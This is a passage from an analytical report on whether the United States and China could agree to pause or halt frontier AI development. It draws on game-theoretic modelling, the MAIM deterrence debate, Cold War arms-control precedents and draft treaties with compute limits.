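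Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. It lowers the simulated risk of a 36-month pause by about a third, and Gan applies the same cut to the game's 10% risk. Cooperation is then worth 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and gives each country more to spend on monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

A follower with equal compute that starts six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for monitoring at the baseline cost. At half that cost, a window of 3.45 months would be enough, so an agreement could at least begin. China is probably somewhere between the equal-compute case and the baseline. Given the national totals cited earlier, it could do its own research at about 37% of the American pace. In the two nearest cases Gan reports, cooperation ends after 8 months at 27% and after 2.5 months at 42%.

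Because the time limit comes from the addition of new chips, an agreement could address it directly by limiting how many each country installs. Gan does not test such a limit, because compute in the model grows regardless of what the two sides agree. Whether the limit would work matters for long pauses, such as the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

### How far to trust the dates

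Gan assumed the national payoffs and the cost of monitoring rather than measuring them, and the dates are sensitive to both. The agreement also depends on a race being dangerous enough that both countries want to avoid it, but not so dangerous that neither would restart development if the other cheated. The game's catastrophe risks are milder than those in the takeoff simulations. With the simulated risks of 2.3% for a joint pause and 80% for a race, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before that, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart development is not credible. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, both countries gain little from avoiding a race, and the agreement collapses within days at the baseline monitoring cost.

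The game also assumes that a cheating follower gains a decisive advantage by passing the leader's frozen models. In the simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day passes those models, but the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still completes the takeoff period first. The follower's breakout is therefore worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it to coerce the leader.

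Even where the model's values support an agreement, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because two countries that have signed will still race if each expects the other to. The game shows when cooperation could hold, but does not predict that two suspicious governments would cooperate. But it covers only one review date, and repeated dealings might make cooperation easier.

The largest omission from Gan's model is the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspections expose military secrets. Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, whereas Coe and Vaynman treat the budget for inspectors as negligible next to the costs of arming and war, and count only the exposure. If they are right about budgets, monitoring may be much cheaper than Gan assumes, and its expense would not end the agreement at month 18.9. But the exposure could prevent the agreement from ever starting. With Gan's numbers,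 a monitoring cost just 74% higher rules out cooperation from the first day, and a government that feared for its military secrets might well put the cost that high. Exposure could also make a breakout more valuable to the side that learned more, an effect that no budget would include.

### Deterrence without an agreement

Each country might still hold the other back by threatening to disable its most dangerous AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made this argument in 2025 and called the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

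They reason that a country with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even make its rivals' nuclear forces ineffective. No promise of good behaviour would reassure those rivals, who would also suffer if the builder lost control. The rivals would therefore rather disable the project than wait, and at present they could, because frontier AI depends on large, poorly protected sites. If every government knows this, each has much less to gain from racing to build superintelligence.

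Under MAIM, a country threatens to stop its rival before the rival succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. In Gan's game, a country instead threatens to answer a breakout by restarting its own programme, so it has to be fast enough to compete. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, present MAIM as a way to get through some dangerous years until better verification is possible. They argue that the main thing to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers.

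Some critics doubt that superintelligence would bring such dominance. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts the whole scheme, and he and Oscar Delaney have also pointed out that the two countries are only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an unbeatable one. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon, who expects nuclear forces to survive superintelligence, adds that no country could test a disarming attack under real conditions. Karl Mueller notes in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so even a mistaken fear could prompt an attack.

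### Can each side see what the other is doing?

MAIM requires each government to notice a dangerous project in time and to leave harmless ones alone. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either government could, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A rival can see chips and data centres but not a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials in Washington in January 2025 when it released R1, a model built with far less computing power than its American rivals. A government could also see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was pursuing superintelligence. Spying on a rival's progress also lets a country copy the work, which gives the rival more reason to hide it.

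High stakes make these errors more dangerous. If a government thinks being dominated would be 20 times as bad as the consequences of attacking its rival's project, it should attack once it puts the chance of imminent dominance at 5%. Even if that estimate is accurate, 19 out of 20 such attacks would hit a project that posed no such threat. Arnold adds that each side knows the other is making the same calculation, which gives both a further reason to strike first.

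Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They expect a recursion to produce superintelligence in months or years, while another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the second half of the takeoff lasts about three months, which would leave little time to gather intelligence, argue about it and act.

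The reply is partly fair, since governments may well consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a doctrine for it. But MAIM then has to make the situation safer than it would otherwise be. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on talks, agreed red lines, openness and inspections to do this, and several of these need a rival's cooperation. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe applies especially strongly here, because an inspector who learns how close a project is to success may also learn how to stop it.

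### Who did it, and what happens next?

If a state secretly disables a rival's project, the rival might not know whether anyone attacked it, or who, because training runs and data centres also fail by accident. Wildeford and Delaney count this against MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so nobody needs to identify the attacker. They argue that the risk of sabotage alone makes a project less attractive.

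That holds for the decision to start a project, but not for what follows an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja also want mild interference to warn the rival that it has crossed a line before anyone does something worse. The warning fails if the rival thinks it had an accident or blames a third country. The attacker could privately claim responsibility, but that invites a response. In the RAND collection, Mueller points out that the defender has the same difficulty, because a country cannot credibly threaten to punish attacks on its AI projects if it may never learn who carried them out.

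It is also unclear whether the violence would stay limited. In the RAND paper *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) evaluate the proposal. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, they call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warn that an attack might come too early, on poor intelligence. They also question whether the threat would deter. A government that continues its project loses it only if an attack comes and succeeds, so it may prefer that risk to giving the project up.

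Hendrycks and Khoja respond that seeking total dominance is the real aggression, and that norms will shift as governments grasp the stakes. MAIM could also help without stopping a project, since a threatened country has to divert money from research to protection. If that country continued despite warnings, others would know its intentions and could justify stronger measures. This makes it harder for a government to press ahead unnoticed, but it could also turn a dispute over a research project into a war. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

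The arrangement also depends on AI projects staying vulnerable to covert interference. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum see promise in deterrence as an alternative to racing, since each side would slow the other down. But they warn that if projects became very resistant to covert interference, the only threat left would be open military attack, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. They also think deterrence could slow AI development but not stop it permanently.

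Hendrycks and Khoja advise countries not to harden their projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. But the leading country has strong reasons to harden its project, because keeping its research secret lengthens its lead, and many measures against theft would also make sabotage harder. To follow this advice, a government would have to leave its most valuable technology exposed to its main rival and trust that rival not to steal it. A government seems unlikely to accept this for long without the kind of verified agreement that MAIM is supposed to make possible.

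Several RAND researchers would rely less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare to withstand whatever advanced AI brings, including an adversary's new military capabilities, without trying to win the race or restrict it. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack the rival's laboratories. But such preparations would do less to protect the country against a superintelligence that had escaped its makers' control.

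## What earlier agreements between rivals show

Since 1945, hostile governments have debated putting a dangerous technology under international ownership, let inspectors into their factories, counted each other's missiles by satellite, and agreed on rules of conduct for their warships. The important details in each case are what the agreement limited, how the parties checked it, who could refuse, and what happened afterwards.

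### An international owner for the atom

In March 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal completed a plan to give them up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call it the most detailed American proposal of its time. Its drafters, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, did not think inspections would be enough. They wanted a United Nations agency to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous facility itself, while countries kept their own power plants. The agency would spread its facilities among several countries so that no country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

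President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch changed it. His version of June 1946 removed the Soviet veto in atomic matters, promised violators "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and began with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States could therefore have learned what the Soviet Union had and then withdrawn, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that the plan made them give up both at the start. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Under his plan, countries would destroy all atomic bombs within three months, the veto would stay, and each country would punish its own violators.

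In December the UN's atomic commission voted ten to none for the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked it.

A fairer plan would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, uses Stalin's cables to show that Stalin approved a public call for permanent international inspection in November 1946, while that programme continued. Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes would each have been enough to make the talks fail. One was the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, since any access that could reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to the Soviet Union's survival.

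The episode also shows the risk of relying on a lead. In 1944 two senior American science officials wrote that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought Soviet industry was far too primitive for that, and many in Washington expected the American monopoly to last much longer. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

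### Inspectors in nuclear plants

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. The other members promise not to acquire them and in return get access to peaceful nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the treaty mainly restrained those countries rather than the two rivals. The treaty is therefore a better precedent for a joint American and Chinese effort to keep dangerous AI from others than for a pause by both countries.

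*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance. Each country declares its nuclear material and where it keeps it. Inspectors typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. They measure many containers roughly and a random sample precisely. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for at least a 90% chance of detecting when enough for one bomb is missing, an amount it sets at 8 kg for plutonium. Its verification budget in 2022 was about $150 million, far less than a large AI data centre costs. This supports Coe and Vaynman's view that the cost of inspectors rarely prevents an agreement.

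These safeguards have an excellent record at declared sites. Baker found no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity of material from one. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that the IAEA failed to notice, and Iraq came close to making a bomb. Governments responded in the 1990s with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors ask for access to almost any location. Countries can decline to adopt it, and inspectors still depend largely on tips from national intelligence services to know where to look. For 2021, the agency had not finished checking for undeclared activity in 60 of the 132 countries that had the protocol in force.

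Baker cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while they were members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. None acquired them as a member, though North Korea left the treaty and then built the bomb. The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council, but governments decide what to do about it. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

### Satellites first, then inspectors

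The 1972 agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) bound the United States and the Soviet Union to caps on long-range missile launchers and missile defences. Soviet negotiators refused inspectors because they feared spying, so the only official means of checking compliance was remote observation, mostly by satellite. The caps suited this method because they covered things satellites could see, such as missile silos, which are large, fixed and hard to hide. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which gave the United States years of warning before the radar could have worked. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke the treaty on missile defences.

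By 1987 the Soviet Union was willing to admit inspectors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. According to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), the two sides had destroyed 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles by May 1991. Over 13 years the United States carried out 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 540. Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at one of the other's missile plants. This mattered at the Soviet plant in Votkinsk because, according to the National Academies Press' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, workers there were now assembling a permitted missile that looked much like a banned one.

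The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. Baker tentatively concludes that American intelligence had worked well enough. The case is a poor test of inspections, because they had ended 13 years before the accusation and had only covered declared sites. But it shows that a country can detect a violation and still fail to reverse it. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, could build as many of these missiles as it liked.

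### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and then expanded its secret programme. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

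*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which compares agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, concludes that the lack of formal verification permitted such violations. Inspections might have made cheating harder, but they may not have stopped it, because a vaccine laboratory can look much like a weapons laboratory. The Soviet Union might also have refused to sign a convention that required inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, partly because it could have exposed commercial secrets and work on defences against biological attack.

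### Trade pressure and emergency lines

Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), lists damage to the ozone layer among the threats that states with opposed world views have managed together (*America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, GCSP, 2026). The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals responsible, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Members had to stop buying these chemicals from non-members, and later had to stop selling to them, so countries that stayed out lost customers and suppliers. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money for substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

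Cheating could also be detected by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. Measurements pointed to eastern China as a major source, and emissions fell again after the discovery.

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for putting pressure on countries that refuse to join an agreement, although nobody can say how much its trade rules achieved on their own, since money and substitutes also helped. CFCs were also a much easier problem than AI, because chemical companies could develop replacements and no government thought that CFCs would decide the balance of power.

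Other agreements placed no limits on weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. President Johnson used it during the Middle East war of 1967 to tell Moscow that American planes were flying to help a damaged American ship, the *Liberty*, rather than to join the fighting.

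The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 barred American and Soviet warships from simulating attacks on each other and gave them signals to explain their movements. It needed no inspectors because captains could see violations themselves. Officers from the two navies met regularly to review complaints. The agreement did not settle every dispute, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea over the right to pass through Soviet waters.

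Neither arrangement slowed the arms race, but each made it less likely that one side would mistake an accident for an attack. The AI incident channel that came up in diplomacy in 2026 has the same purpose. It could matter if one country's training run failed and its government suspected sabotage.

### Which conditions recur

Agreements seem to work better when they need few parties, limit things outsiders can count, address a danger both sides fear, reward countries for joining, and let others detect cheating early enough to respond. The table leaves out the shared danger because it was present in every case.

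| | Few parties | Countable objects | Reward for joining | Timely detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan** | Two that mattered | Mostly | Nuclear energy | Untested | Never adopted |
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty** | No | Yes | Nuclear energy | Good at declared sites | Mostly held |
| **SALT agreements of 1972** | Yes | Yes | Limits on the rival | Yes | Mostly held |
| **INF Treaty** | Yes | Yes | Rival's missiles destroyed | Yes | Held for over 20 years, then collapsed |
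| **Biological Weapons Convention** | No | No | Little | No | Large secret programme |
| **Montreal Protocol** | No | Yes, by weight | Trade and money | Yes, since damage was slow | Production nearly ended |
| **Incidents at Sea Agreement** | Yes | Yes | Fewer collisions | Immediate | Mostly held |

A shared danger clearly isn't enough to make an agreement succeed, since it existed in 1946 and when the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons. A small number of parties isn't essential either, because nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol. Success is more closely associated with having objects that can be counted and detecting violations in time, as the formal models would predict.

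Seven well-known cases cannot prove the pattern, though. The same two governments dominate most of them, so they are not independent trials. Negotiators may also have chosen silos and missiles because they were easy to count, and left harder problems alone. Baker adds that outsiders would not know about violations a government hid well enough.

It is also hard to tell whether a treaty changed anything. In 2002 the United States and Russia signed a treaty to cut their long-range warheads that had no verification methods of its own. American intelligence expected Russia to comply anyway, because its arsenal was expensive to maintain. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the 1946 talks are a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They think studying how officials reasoned at each step is more useful than drawing a lesson from the failure itself.

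China is largely missing from this evidence. It belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, but it has never accepted a treaty limit on the size of its missile force. McNamara notes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that several arms control treaties have collapsed in recent years, and Kimball (2026) reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their nuclear arsenals.

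### How AI differs

Governments owned nuclear technology in the 1940s, whereas private companies build most frontier AI and have a reason to lobby against limits. A treaty could still govern AI. The Montreal Protocol limited what private chemical companies could make, and IAEA inspectors visit commercial power plants. In both cases governments had to impose the rules on their own firms.

AI also has uses across the whole economy, whereas nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, as AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out. A broad ban on AI would therefore sacrifice far more than a ban on a class of missile. A limit on only the largest training runs would not affect most existing uses, but would delay the stronger models that companies most want to sell.

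Copying is a more serious difficulty. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and a country that gives some away has less left, whereas copying a trained model takes nothing from its owner. AI Frontiers argues that AI has no input that a few countries can control as they control bomb material, because chips already reach China through smugglers and better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. Baker is more hopeful about verifying one narrower activity, training models on thousands of specialised chips. He thinks that with enough preparation, including ways to inspect chips without exposing what they compute, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame. But this verification would cover only how developers train models, and it wouldn't show who already has copies.

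The pace of change may be even harder to manage. A limit on FLOP weakens whenever a better algorithm does the same work with less computing, while a limit on missiles can remain useful for decades. Baker observes that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and the Soviet Union took 15 years to go from refusing missile inspectors to accepting them. In Gan's baseline, an AI pause breaks down after less than 19 months. Two governments that waited for a crisis before building trust would probably not have time to strengthen inspections this gradually.

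The rewards of competing also differ. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can strike back after a surprise attack, and they see no such plateau for AI. If they are right, two countries with equal AI would still have reason to push ahead, so parity would be a weaker basis for a deal than it was in the Cold War. There has also been no AI disaster that showed everyone the danger, as the bombing of Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

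### The quarrel over the nuclear analogy

Some scholars think comparing AI to nuclear technology does more harm than good. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting Past the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy"), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) argue that it is a mistake to assume the two work alike because both are revolutionary. Regulators know what the danger from nuclear technology is, though not always where it is, but Su and Jia argue that neither regulators nor developers can say in advance what danger AI will pose. They compare AI to solar power, which spreads through many independent users, and fear that nuclear-style control would stifle open research and widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

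The American and Chinese economies depend on each other, whereas the Cold War blocs barely traded with each other, so it is also a mistake to treat the United States and China as a new version of the United States and the Soviet Union. This dependence could make cooperation easier than in 1946, because both sides have more to lose from a breakdown. But other countries now have more influence than they did then, and a deal between two governments might leave out some that matter.

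American critics reach similar conclusions. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that AI development is too widespread to lock down and that governments should focus on norms of responsible behaviour. AI Frontiers argues for standard-setting bodies like the one for civil aviation. Such approaches might work well for ordinary products, but the Biological Weapons Convention offered roughly the same thing as norms without checks, and it did not restrain the Soviet Union.

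Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and defends the comparison. Hatz finds that researchers' arguments rarely depend on the two technologies being the same. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan, and use the bold proposals of 1946 to argue that governments should consider equally bold ones now. But the review included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations, so it was likely to find that researchers considered the history useful. It also shows only that the comparison helps people think, not that a nuclear-style treaty would work.

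The two camps are partly talking about different things. Su and Jia reject non-proliferation as a model, but they too would control the components through which AI spreads rather than its finished uses, which is close to what supporters of chip controls want. Vermeer (2024) argues in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that the right model depends on the kind of AI. A nuclear-style structure may suit systems that are very dangerous, need large resources and rely on physical equipment that outsiders can monitor. The rules for genetic engineering may be a better guide for AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain. The largest training runs now fit the first description, and downloadable models fit the second. Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the American frontier, so a capability can move from the first category to the second before negotiators agree on a text.

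## Draft agreements and proposed institutions

People who design AI agreements disagree about how much restraint and inspection the United States and China could accept. Some propose only that the two governments compare how they test models. Others want them to open their data centres to each other's inspectors and stop training stronger models for years.

### Safety in parallel

After President Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes using it for "AI safety in parallel", in which each country does safety work because it considers the work necessary for its own security, whatever the other does. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" would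 be a bonus on top of this work but are probably out of reach for now.

The two governments would warn each other about new threats and share ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen or evading human control. Independent experts could discuss less sensitive matters. The United States has done technical safety research for longer, while China has four years of experience with detailed AI rules, including compulsory registration and testing of models.

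Sharing tests carries some risk, because working out how to test for an ability can be close to working out how to build it. Sheehan would weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it.

The talks could also give each side a more accurate view of the other. A government that knows nothing about its rival's precautions will assume there are none. American officials could not simply trust a Chinese promise, but they would learn from a long technical conversation whether their counterparts had thought seriously about a danger. Such information could be enough to bring about restraint if both countries prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, but not if each would rather race while the other holds back.

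Sharing safety methods might help even then, as it did in Gan's simulations, but officials who met only occasionally would probably share much less than Gan assumed.

The proposal is easy to accept because neither country would have to limit anything or admit inspectors, and either could stop talking at any time. Sheehan concedes that it may be insufficient. He also rules out bargaining. If Chinese officials offered safety work only in return for looser American controls on chip exports, he would walk away, because he thinks a half-hearted concession would not produce real safety. That seems right for research, which needs people who want to solve the problem, but it is less convincing for limits on development, which a government can respect without enthusiasm. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to missile limits largely because each got limits on the other in exchange.

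### Slowing down only if others do

A developer that is afraid to slow down alone can promise to slow down if others do. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses new commitments about a slowdown that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made in September 2026. Outsiders cannot judge such promises unless they know how a company uses its chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) therefore suggests that each company log all its computing work and publish how it divides its compute. In its example, a company cuts the share for research on new capabilities from 66% to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, that research would slow to about 55% of its former speed.

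Dean and Larsen warn that simple logging would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to mislabel their work. They think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Publishing the figures would still not force anyone to slow down.

A treaty can include a similar condition by taking effect only after certain countries have joined. In the earlier example, each country gets 4 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race, while a country that holds back alone gets 0. A country that signs a conditional treaty gets 4 if its rival also signs and 1 if its rival refuses, because the treaty then binds neither country. A country that refuses gets 1 in both cases. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, and neither country risks getting 0.

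The condition removes the fear of going first but does not prevent cheating later. If racing alone is worth 5, a country's best strategy is to sign, wait for the treaty to take effect and then race in secret. A conditional treaty therefore needs as much verification as any other.

The condition for a treaty to take effect also matters. The Montreal Protocol took effect once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it controls, had joined. A two-thirds rule based on compute would work badly for AI, because the United States alone has more than that share and could be bound while China remained free. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires 44 named countries to ratify it, and it has never taken effect because some of them, including the United States and China, have not done so. An AI treaty would have to require ratification by both countries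 so that neither was bound alone, but this would let either one block it.

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed another kind of conditional treaty in 2025. Training above a compute threshold would require audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risk proved unacceptable. Governments might sign this more readily than an immediate halt because it would place few limits on them until auditors found a danger. But the pause order would then come when a powerful model was nearly ready and its owner had the most to lose by stopping.

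### An international agency and a chip agreement

Several proposals would have a permanent body check compliance. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes four possible institutions. A commission would establish what experts agree on, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. The UN has since created a scientific panel on AI with a similar purpose. A governance organisation would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly check that they do. A third body would give poorer countries access to advanced AI, and a joint research project would bring together leading safety researchers. Only the governance organisation could restrain a developer, and governments would have to give it that power.

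*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) adds a way to enforce the standards. Each country would regulate its own largest training runs, for example by requiring tests before release and reports on how data centres use their chips. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would certify that these rules were good enough. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips.

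This would give countries a clear reason to join, much as the Montreal Protocol did by making non-members give up trade with members. Most countries import all their advanced chips, so the threat of losing access to them is serious. The threat is weaker against China, which already faces American export controls and has companies such as Huawei that design their own chips. Washington could offer to sell China better chips in return for certified rules, but it would then give up part of its lead in compute.

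The agency would also need a way to decide that a powerful member had broken the rules. If it had to refer breaches to the UN Security Council, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, could veto any action against themselves.

Other countries might also resent the arrangement. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) describes the choice facing states that cannot build frontier AI. If they rely on American or Chinese systems, the supplier can steal their data, restrict the service or withhold its best models. If they avoid those systems, they become weaker. A chip agreement could help by guaranteeing chips to every country with good rules. But it could also make these states more dependent, because the countries that already dominate AI would decide which rules were good enough.

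Belfield also considers a project in which the United States and its allies develop frontier AI together. This might let allies share control over the technology, but it would exclude China and leave it facing a stronger rival, which might intensify the race.

### A halt until superintelligence is safe

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went much further in November 2025, publishing a complete draft agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades.

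The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other states with significant power over AI development. The agreement's other members would accept the rules without a seat on the council. Scher and colleagues want few governments to decide on changes to the agreement, so that it can be updated quickly as technology develops. But if the United States and China have equal votes, either could block a change, so the council would act quickly only when they agreed.

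The rules for training depend on the total amount of computation.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit is low by current standards. Training GPT-4 in 2023 took about 20 times as much computation, and training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as much. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

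Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. An *H100-equivalent* is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of these chips fill two standard servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. One H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. At half that speed in practice, 16 of them would pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in two weeks but would need about four years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster could therefore escape the monitoring rule but could not easily break the ban. Intelligence agencies and police would look for larger clusters through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections.

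Limits on computation would not be enough, because better algorithms would steadily weaken them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could have matched R1 by about April 2026, 15 months after R1's release. After five years, the original methods would need more than 200 times as much computation to match a run of the permitted size. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have brought about as much progress as two ordinary years.

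The draft agreement bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would defeat the monitoring. Work on specialised AI, such as self-driving cars, could continue. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. To check what they were doing, governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence.

Members would deny chips and chip-making equipment to countries that did not join. A country that worked towards superintelligence would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and eventually other action to disrupt its project. That last step resembles the sabotage that mutual assured AI malfunction relies on, but governments would have agreed beforehand on what justified it.

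Outsiders face this pressure because a smaller agreement would delay AI development only briefly. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next developer would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and in a couple of years if only China joined it. They expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly every other country, with help from security guarantees, access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, sanctions. Protection from a disaster might make joining worthwhile for a country without frontier AI, but one that hoped to build its own industry would have to give up that hope under rules it could not vote on.

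The halt has no end date. It could end once researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems, experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, and governments had good protection against misuse. A globally monitored project could then continue development cautiously. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government might consider cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence itself if it suspected a secret project elsewhere.

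### Would governments accept a halt?

Scher and colleagues say that the political will does not exist. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding restrictions as concern grows. They also think a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade any government.

Whether rivals cooperate may depend heavily on what their leaders value, as well as on whether they are convinced of the danger. In Gan's agreement game, even a 25% risk was too low to sustain cooperation, because each country valued control of the future so highly. A leader who cared much more about survival would accept a halt at far lower risks.

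The draft's designers admit that the United States would give up its lead. Its lead in model quality is only months, but its much larger advantage in compute would lose most of its value because nobody could use that compute for a large training run. China would give up less, so American leaders have more reason to refuse than Chinese leaders do.

Critics also worry about a system that tracks chips, training runs and individual researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more than the tracking system would. This reply is strong if superintelligence is only a few years away, but if it is much further off, people would live under surveillance for decades to prevent a distant threat.

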